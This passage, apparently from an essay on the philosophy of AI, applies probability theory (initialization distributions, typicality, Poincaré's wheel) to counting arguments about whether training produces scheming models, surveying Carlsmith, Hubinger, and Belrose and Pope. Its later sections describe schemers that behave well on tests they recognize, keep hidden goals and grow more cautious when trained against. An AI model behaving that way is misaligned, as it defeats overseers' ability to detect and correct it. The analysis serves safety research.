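A training program draws the starting weights from a distribution that the developer wrote down, whereas nobody drew the initial state of a gas from a known distribution. The distribution of starting weights and the random choice of batches together determine the distribution of outcomes. In the two-well toy landscape, with starting weights centred on 0.5, about 69 per cent of runs end near +1. This percentage is a property of the protocol that anyone can check by launching a thousand runs, and it doesn't depend on treating equal volumes as equally probable.

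The draw isn't strictly random, because the program computes its numbers from the seed by a fixed formula. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion starts, and a developer may type in 0 or 42. But a good generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated starts, so almost any way of choosing seeds should give the same frequencies over many runs.

One objection is that the developer chooses the distribution. If the developer centres the starting weights on −0.5, the share that ends near +1 drops to 31 per cent. Both distributions describe real chance processes, and the landscape gives no basis for ranking one above the other. The share also depends on how the developer selects models. A developer who launches two runs with the original initialization, and keeps a model that ended near +1 if either run produced one, will keep such a model 90 per cent of the time.

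Suppose we don't know which initialization the developer will use, but think the one centred on 0.5 is three times as likely as the other. Our probability that a run ends near +1 is then about 60 per cent. A developer could measure the 69 and 31 per cent in this calculation as frequencies, but the three-to-one odds are our opinion about which initialization the developer will choose.

Still, the microcanonical measure also depends on a description of the system, including the energy of the gas and the size of its box, and physicists don't usually think this makes it arbitrary. The outcome distribution has a similar status once the protocol is fixed. But a few measurable numbers describe the box, whereas a protocol involves many choices, some of which the developer may not have made yet. The outcome distribution is therefore privileged for questions about a particular protocol, but there is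 no corresponding distribution for training in general.

### Typicality

The typicality view avoids choosing a single measure. On this view, we can expect a result if it holds for nearly all starting states, and any reasonable measure will do as long as all reasonable measures agree about which sets of states are tiny. Myrvold quotes Sheldon Goldstein's argument that a gas away from equilibrium will reach it reasonably quickly unless its state or its dynamics are "ridiculously special".

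In physics, the relevant probabilities are so small that they remain negligible under many different measures. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are in the left half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Under any measure that makes no set of states more than a million times as probable as this one does, that probability is still below 10⁻²⁴.

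But typicality by volume can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose we open a thermos flask and find ice cubes in warm water. Myrvold points out that Goldstein's reasoning works equally well backwards in time, so it implies that the contents were probably at a uniform temperature a short while ago, when obviously someone put the ice in. He concludes that we shouldn't judge how probable a state is by volume alone. Frigg (2010) adds that physicists mix several typicality arguments, and that the one with the strongest conclusion fails for technical reasons.

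Developers can also prepare unusual states. Liu and colleagues made bad starting points by training on random labels. A random draw of weights would practically never produce such a starting point, so we would ignore them if we relied on typicality.

In a space with many dimensions, a set with a tiny probability under one reasonable measure may have a large probability under another. Suppose a network has a million weights. One developer draws them from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and another uses 1.01. Consider the set of starts whose average squared weight is below 1.01. The first developer's draw misses this set about once in a trillion times, while the second developer's draw lands outside it almost every time. A property typical under both measures must therefore hold in two almost completely separate sets of starts. A 1 per cent change in scale may well make no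 difference to what a network learns, but Peleg and Hein found that much larger changes do.

Typicality also applies only to outcomes with probabilities near zero or one. It might justify expecting a run of a standard protocol to reach a low loss, but it doesn't apply to a 69 to 31 split, because neither outcome is typical.

### Poincaré's wheel

The method of arbitrary functions can give probabilities between these extremes. Poincaré (1912), in *Calcul des Probabilités*, considers a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black. A fixed pointer shows the colour when the wheel stops after a spin. We don't know how the spins vary, yet the probability of red must be very close to one half.

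Let f(θ) be the probability density of the total angle θ through which the wheel turns. Suppose that θ is never more than A, that the slope of f is never steeper than M, and that each sector has width ε. Across a red sector and the black one next to it, f can change by at most 2Mε, so their probabilities differ by at most 2Mε × ε. There are A/(2ε) such pairs. Adding them up gives

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ MAε

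For example, if angles are measured in turns and f rises linearly from zero to a peak at 10 turns, then falls linearly to zero at 20, its slope has magnitude 0.01. With 40 sectors, ε is 0.025 and the bound is 0.005, so the probability of red is between 49.75 and 50.25 per cent. With two sectors, ε is 0.5 and the bound guarantees only that the probability is between 45 and 55 per cent.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the same proportion of spin speeds must lead to red in any small range of speeds, as long as the range isn't too small. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls this property of the wheel microconstancy and the proportion the strike ratio. If only a third of the sectors were red, the strike ratio would be one third. Second, the distribution of speeds must be nearly flat over such small ranges. A croupier who could control a spin of ten turns to within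 about 0.25 per cent, the width of one sector, could break this condition and get red nearly every time.

Poincaré admits that we couldn't calculate anything if we knew nothing about f. He needs only a bound on its slope, but that is still an assumption about probabilities. His result becomes exact as the sectors get narrower, and Hopf later noted that faster spins have a similar effect. Strevens doubts that the limit of ever faster spins matters, because people spin real wheels at limited speeds.

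Philosophers disagree about where the smooth distribution comes from. Strevens uses the actual frequencies of spin speeds in long series of spins, and requires that the frequencies in other series would have been smooth if those series had taken place. Myrvold starts from the degrees of belief that a reasonable person could have about the initial state. If the dynamics turn all of them into nearly the same probability for an outcome, he calls that probability an epistemic chance. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* also starts from reasonable degrees of belief.

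De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the method can't make probabilities objective. It is a mathematical theorem, so the probabilities that come out are of the same kind as those put in, whether degrees of belief or frequencies. It does provide robustness, since many different inputs lead to nearly the same output. This seems right, but it is much less of a problem for training than for gases, because the random number generator already supplies frequencies of starting weights and the method only has to add robustness. If the method applied to a protocol, it would partly answer the objection that the initialization distribution is the designer's choice, because many choices would lead to the same outcome shares.

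### From the wheel to intermingled basins

In Ly and Gong's experiments with riddled basins, tiny changes to the starting weights led to different end points. This looks like the opposite of stable probabilities. But a roulette wheel is also unpredictable on any single spin, and its frequencies are stable because red and black alternate so finely. Intermingled basins could have the same effect on training. (This is an inference from the mathematics of the wheel, not an experimental finding.)

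Let s(w) be the share of starts in a small neighbourhood of w that lead to a destination D, and let p(w) be the density of the initialization distribution. If p hardly changes within a neighbourhood, the share of all runs that reach D is

P(D) ≈ ∫ s(w) p(w) dw

If s(w) has the same value s everywhere, P(D) is approximately s for every smooth initialization distribution. A developer could then move or widen the distribution without changing how often runs reach D, even though nobody could predict the result of a single run.

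By a theorem of Lebesgue, as the neighbourhood around a random starting point shrinks, the share of it that leads to D almost always tends to 0 or 1. On the wheel, this happens once the range of speeds fits inside one sector. A constant share is therefore possible only above some scale, and p must be smooth at that scale. Ly and Gong's deep network looks promising in this respect, because near one starting point the chance of reaching a different destination hardly depended on the size of the change.

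Their result covers different distances around one start, but the method also needs the shares to be the same around different starts, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. More than half the runs near that start must have reached the same destination, although a wider map showed a great many destinations. The same one could dominate around every start, but it seems more likely that the dominant destination varies from start to start.

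A direct test would be to launch a few hundred runs from each of several small neighbourhoods and compare the share of runs that reach each outcome. With 300 runs from each of two neighbourhoods, a difference of 15 percentage points would usually be clear. Testing a rare outcome would require far more runs.

### When the frequencies are not stable

The method fails if the shares differ between regions of weight space. Suppose 30 per cent of the starts in every small neighbourhood of one region lead to D, and 60 per cent do in every small neighbourhood of another. An initialization that puts 80 per cent of its starts in the first region and the rest in the second sends 36 per cent of runs to D. One that puts 20 per cent in the first and the rest in the second sends 54 per cent. Small changes to the initialization would have little effect, so a developer who tried only a few similar distributions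 could wrongly conclude that the frequency is the same for all initializations.

The toy landscape without noise is an extreme case, because its two basins are so large that anyone who can choose the starting point can choose where the run ends. Most separate basins with simple boundaries would behave this way. The method therefore applies, if at all, to the networks whose individual runs are hardest to predict.

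Changing the protocol can also change the shares themselves. If someone repaints the wheel, the strike ratio changes, and if the wheel wobbles, there may be no constant ratio. Similarly, changing the learning rate, the data or the length of training changes which starting points lead to which destinations. Ly and Gong found that destinations became reproducible at low learning rates, so changing this one setting can remove the fine mixing that the method relies on.

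Even if an extra stage of training leaves the later dynamics unchanged, it can change how often runs reach each outcome by starting them from a region that random initialization practically never reaches. Outcome frequencies from the original protocol would carry over only if runs starting in that region had the same frequencies, and Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that they can differ.

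## What does this do to arguments about the likelihood of scheming?

The counting argument for scheming has five steps:

1. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power later, models with a very wide range of goals will try to do well in training.
2. Models that do well for other reasons need much more specific goals.
3. So schemers make up most of the models that do well in training. (This step needs a measure.)
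4. Training picks each kind of model with a probability close to its share under that measure.
5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

There are infinitely many possible goals, so the claim that most of them lead to scheming has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure. Measuring by volume in parameter space would be justified if training reached equilibrium, but deep networks don't seem to mix across basins. Anyone who measures the schemers' share by volume therefore needs another reason to believe that training produces schemers in proportion to that share.

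### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the direct inference from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument and gives it little weight. Under this argument, every individual model that earns high reward is equally likely. He compares this to guessing where Bob will eat. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, counting restaurants is a poor guide to his choice. If we don't know what he prefers, we might give each cuisine, rather than each restaurant, the same probability.

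The choice makes an enormous difference. Carlsmith considers four kinds of model that could earn high reward: models with the goal the developers specified, models with a different goal that happened to earn as much reward in training, models that want reward itself, and schemers. Equal probability for each kind gives schemers 25 per cent. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, equal probability for each goal would make a schemer practically certain. (His own estimate is also about 25 per cent, but it doesn't come from this calculation. It is his subjective probability of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and comes from ordinary training methods.)

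Carlsmith also points out that even a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ could be easy to overcome. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of possible goals, 100 steps are enough, and a large run may have more than a million. But this works only if training selects against schemers. If a schemer and an honest model gave identical outputs on every training example, their losses would be equal and the data would favour neither. He hopes that schemers will do slightly worse, because working out when to behave well and when to act on their own goals uses resources that other models can devote to the task.

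He is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. Many different goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids schemers. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

### The same argument for overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that answers new questions correctly has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorized its training data can do anything on new inputs. Far more functions are of the second kind, so by the same reasoning, training should produce networks that memorize.

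Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. A function picked at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Real networks do far better. Researchers have made networks that fail on new data by rewarding failure on a held-out set. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new images, but other networks nearby in weight space also fitted the training data and scored below 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

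Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. We could even give any event a probability of one half by counting only two outcomes, that it happens or that it doesn't. They apply the parody to the hazy argument too, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit.

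The parody is decisive against counting functions but weaker against measuring volume, because networks with random weights that fit the training data also do much better than chance on new examples. Measuring volume would therefore not lead us to expect that networks only memorize. The parody also has limited force against the hazy argument. We know that overfitting is rarer than we would expect from a count because people have trained and tested many networks, and we have no comparable record for scheming in very capable models.

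Belrose and Pope also object that the strict argument treats a goal as a separate component, as if training could fill a "goal slot" with paperclips or staples and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They think that a model learns many habits of behaviour suited to different contexts, and that a goal is just a description people give to some of those habits. If they are right, possible goals are not alternatives that training selects between, so counting them doesn't show how likely scheming is. Scheming could still be common, but we would have to estimate directly how often training produces it.

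### What should be counted?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had used a counting argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). In the online discussion of the essay, he replied that he had never meant to count functions. He thought the count should cover algorithms, for example by counting shorter programs more heavily. He was also willing to measure volumes in weight space, but said nobody understands it well enough to do this properly.

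Belrose answered that the correct version of the argument would use the distribution from which the training program actually draws the starting weights. Because that version wouldn't need the principle of indifference, Belrose wouldn't call it a counting argument. There is good reason to favor that distribution once a developer has fixed the training protocol. But the claim that schemers take up most of the volume then becomes empirical, and Belrose thought it could easily be false. Nobody in the exchange offered a calculation, and Hubinger agreed that it is hard to draw conclusions about a property like deception from a prior over weights.

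The probability we want is the share of networks that scheme after training from every draw from the initialization distribution. We could instead keep only the random draws that already perform well and ask what share of them scheme, but this is a good substitute only if training resembles Bayesian sampling. In small image classifiers, the two methods typically gave common functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other.

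The effect of a factor of ten depends on the ratio of the volumes. Suppose schemers take up three times the volume of other well-performing models, or 75 per cent of the total. If training disfavours them by a factor of ten relative to volume, their share falls to 23 per cent. If they take up a million times the volume, the same bias leaves their share above 99.99 per cent. A counting argument with an extreme ratio could therefore hold even if training matched volume quite poorly, though not if the mismatch were like that in the binary perceptron. But the extreme ratios in the literature are invented examples rather than measurements.

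Later forum discussions returned to the choice of measure. One writer argued that of all the possible weight settings of an enormous transformer that would give a superintelligent system, only a vanishing fraction would give a friendly one. The writer said this holds for almost any measure, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The reply was that a claim about "almost any measure" is itself a counting argument over measures. Sorting models into friendly and unfriendly also reduces a space with a huge number of dimensions to a single label, which can badly distort proportions.

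The critic also drew an analogy with evolution, which has produced legs many times even though perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. By the end, both sides accepted that a count is some evidence and that the details of training matter more. The first writer, using numbers meant only as an illustration, put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, and the chance after pretraining and further training at perhaps 50 per cent.

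### Hubinger's two scenarios

In the talk, Hubinger considers two possibilities, without assuming that training follows any particular measure. Under low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same solution, so we can predict the result from general biases of training, such as a bias towards simple algorithms. Under high path dependence, different runs can produce very different models, and the result depends on the order in which a model acquires its abilities and goals. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but takes both seriously.

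In both scenarios, he assumes that training is demanding enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly. One has the intended goal itself. Another wants to find out what the developers want and do it. The third has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in order to get through training. (He compares them to Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal, who all follow the Bible, but in Pascal's case only to avoid hell.)

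| | Has the intended goal | Defers to the developers | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen if order matters | Goal becomes perfect before the model understands training | Model keeps correcting its idea of whose wishes count | An existing goal becomes long-term |
| What the weights must specify | The whole intended goal | A correct pointer to the developers' wishes | Any simple long-term goal |
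| Extra reasoning on each task | Least | Slightly more | Most |

Under high path dependence, Hubinger expects a model to begin with rough goals that only correlate with the intended one, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. Improving these goals and learning about the world both bring diminishing returns, so he expects training to do some of each. The model will then probably understand the training process before its goals are perfect. At that point, extending one of its rough goals into the distant future would give it a reason to use everything it knows about what the developers want. He thinks this path is short and improves performance immediately, whereas the other two kinds of model need a long series of corrections.

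Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares simplicity and speed. A schemer's goal can be very simple, while the goals of other models get more complex as the developers' wishes do. Schemers are slower because they need extra steps of reasoning, but Hubinger argues that a strong preference for speed would make models worse. His evidence is double descent, the finding that models just large enough to fit their training data can generalize worse than either smaller or larger ones. This evidence about speed is rather indirect, because the same peak in error appears in linear models when they fit noise in directions that the data barely constrain, which is unrelated to computing time.

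His best guess is that training favours deception in both scenarios, but he doesn't know how strongly. He says developers might have to supply 10 bits of selection, or 10,000, to overcome this tendency.

### Low path dependence without mixing

Training runs can agree without mixing, so low path dependence does not require equilibrium. For example, when the starting weights in the toy landscape are centred far to one side, almost every noise-free run ends in the same well, although none crosses between wells. Evidence against mixing is therefore not enough reason to use Hubinger's analysis of high path dependence and ignore his analysis of low path dependence.

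The reverse also happens. If training were an exact Bayesian sampler and schemers held 30 per cent of the posterior, the prior would completely determine how often training produced a schemer, but the seed would decide whether any particular run did. Carlsmith therefore separates three questions that people discuss under the name of path dependence:

- Would a different random initialization give an importantly different model?
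- Would a slightly different training process?
- Does it matter that SGD has to build the model in small steps, instead of jumping straight to the finished one?

Whether it matters that training moves in small steps is crucial to a counting argument, because a count of finished models leaves out how training reaches them. Copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds can generalize differently, so the seed can matter, but Carlsmith notes that this is compatible with training resembling Bayesian sampling. He treats that resemblance as weak evidence that the small steps don't matter, but guesses that they do.

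Hubinger also cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence, since the network eventually finds the exact algorithm whatever it did before. This supports convergence in runs that last long enough, but a developer who stops earlier gets a different model. The same experiment can therefore support low path dependence for long runs and high path dependence for short ones.

Carlsmith also reports hearing several people argue for low path dependence on the grounds that a space with so many dimensions will usually contain a path from a worse solution to a better one. Even if such a path exists, something must move the weights along it during training. In the linear model with two weights, a straight line of perfect fits joins any two solutions, but plain SGD never moves along it. Weight decay or another lasting force could, given enough time.

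### Two arguments that follow the path

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a part of his report, Carlsmith examines two ways scheming could arise during a run, neither of which relies on equilibrium.

In the first story, the model forms an ambitious long-term goal because pursuing it correlates with good performance. Later, the model learns that it is in training and how training works (situational awareness). It then has a reason to do what training rewards until it can pursue its goal freely. Carlsmith considers the origin of the goal one of the weaker parts of this story. Curiosity or a desire for power may help on many tasks, but that doesn't mean training rewards a model for pursuing them beyond the current task. Developers could also include situations in which acting on such goals is penalized. A model without situational awareness would act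 on them anyway, and training would correct it.

He sees several obstacles to this defence. Developers may not think of every harmful goal that goes together with good performance, and they may not know when situational awareness begins. A model pretrained on a huge amount of text may already be close to situational awareness. The goal could also form after that point, for instance when a capable model reflects on its own goals.

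The second argument starts with a model that is already situationally aware but whose goal doesn't yet earn the highest possible reward. SGD will change the model in whatever way is easiest. Many goals lead to scheming, so one of them is probably close to the model's current goal, and the easiest change may be to turn the model into a schemer. For example, a goal of getting gold coins during the current task might become a goal of getting gold coins forever.

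Carlsmith's main objection is that SGD moves in small steps down the slope of the loss, so each step has to improve performance. Wanting coins over a slightly longer period may bring no benefit if scheming helps only when the goal extends far into the future. If the model also needs new machinery for strategic reasoning, it has to change even more before it benefits. He considers this objection fairly strong but can't rule out a gradual route.

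This second argument still relies on a count, but only of goals near the current model. This is an improvement because the perceptron results suggest that local counts predict the outcome of training better than global ones. But a local count can mislead when all schemer-like goals share a requirement that moves them farther from the current model. Suppose there are 100 schemer-like goals and 10 others, each at a random distance between 0 and 1 from the current goal. The nearest goal is schemer-like in 91 per cent of cases. If every schemer-like goal also requires the model to extend its time horizon, and this adds 0.2 to the distance, the figure drops to about 10 per cent.

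A model may also be closer to a non-schemer than to a schemer when it gains situational awareness, because training up to that point pushes it towards something like the intended goal. Carlsmith adds that a real model is probably a messy collection of habits aimed at the current task, and redirecting all of them towards a distant goal would take more work than changing a single goal stored in one place.

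### Would the goal last?

Both arguments assume that a schemer's goal survives the rest of training. Hubinger expects the goal to crystallize. Once the model behaves well for strategic reasons, it performs equally well whether it wants coins or stamps, so the training signal no longer changes the goal. Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if performance doesn't depend on the goal, nothing keeps the goal fixed and it might drift.

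In simple networks, plain SGD preserves differences in the weights that don't affect the loss, while weight decay gradually erases them. So a schemer's goal could persist or drift, depending on the optimizer and the length of the run. But large language models don't usually reach zero loss, and the weights that encode a goal probably affect other behavior too, so training could change the goal as a side effect of improving something else.

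### When behaviour shapes the training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so its current behaviour determines what it learns from next. This doesn't happen in pretraining, where the text is the same whatever the model does. Hubinger says path dependence is especially common in reinforcement learning, because identical set-ups sometimes learn the task and sometimes learn almost nothing. Carlsmith mentions similar examples, collected by Irpan in 2018, in which only the random seed differed.

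A model with one weight θ shows the effect of this feedback. It chooses action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise chooses B, and both actions earn a reward of 1. The simplest rule for reinforcement learning raises θ by η(1 − p) after A and lowers it by ηp after B. The average change is

p × η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ηp = 0

so nothing pulls p towards any particular value. Chance moves it up or down, and the movement slows near 0 and 1, so most long runs end up choosing almost only A or almost only B. If the model instead learned to imitate a fixed dataset with equal numbers of A and B, the average change would be η(½ − p), which pulls every run towards one half. (Developers often subtract the average reward before each update. In this example that stops all learning, and every run keeps the value of p it started with.)

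Feedback can also prevent a model from discovering a better strategy. Suppose a model tries some strategy only once in a million attempts. Over 100,000 attempts, the model never tries it in about 90 per cent of runs, so those runs provide no feedback on whether it gets more reward. If an earlier stage of training raises the rate to one in a thousand, the model will try it in practically every run. A small change to the protocol can therefore determine the outcome for nearly all seeds.

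Hubinger has said that his analysis hardly changes if models can influence their later training, because a deceptive model acts just like an honest one throughout training. He counts everything before the first opportunity for a catastrophic action as training. His argument seems right once both models exist, because models that act alike generate the same data. But a model's influence on its training could still affect which of them develops, since models with different early goals try different things and receive different rewards.

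### Is the lack of equilibrium good news?

If training doesn't reach equilibrium, we lose one justification for using volume to estimate the likelihood of scheming. Whether the failure to equilibrate makes scheming more or less likely depends on how common schemers would be at equilibrium. Suppose 20 per cent of runs pick up a schemer-like goal early and keep it. If schemers would make up 90 per cent of models at equilibrium, the failure to equilibrate has prevented a lot of scheming, but if they would make up only 2 per cent, it has caused most of the scheming that occurs.

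Carlsmith's view is close to the second case. His best guess is that a direct comparison of finished models favours non-schemers, because scheming requires extra reasoning. He therefore thinks a schemer is most likely to arise when SGD happens to find a suitable goal early and gets stuck there, and that scheming is more likely if the path matters. Someone who accepts Hubinger's argument from simplicity should be more hopeful about runs that get stuck, because a run that kept converging would approach the simple solution, which Hubinger thinks is deceptive.

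The lack of equilibrium makes early interventions more valuable, because at equilibrium further training would erase their effects. If runs keep what they learn early, developers can try to give a model good goals before it has situational awareness. Under high path dependence, Hubinger recommends inspecting the model's internals at this stage, because a model that isn't yet deceptive has no reason to hide anything. He is much less hopeful about correcting a deceptive model later. If developers catch it misbehaving and train against the examples, he expects it to keep its goal and become more cautious about when it misbehaves.

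Repeated runs are also more informative when training doesn't mix. A single run that mixed would eventually sample every kind of model in its equilibrium proportions, but a run that stays in one region provides little evidence about the others. The random seed affects some safety-relevant traits, such as cognitive biases in fine-tuned language models. But a schemer behaves well on tests it recognizes, so a hundred models that pass the same behavioural test could all be honest or could include many schemers.

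Developers could partly avoid this problem by inspecting many runs before situational awareness develops, which would also take less compute than finishing them. They would learn how often a protocol produces long-term goals at that stage. They would still need tools to identify a goal inside a network, and they would miss any goal that forms later.
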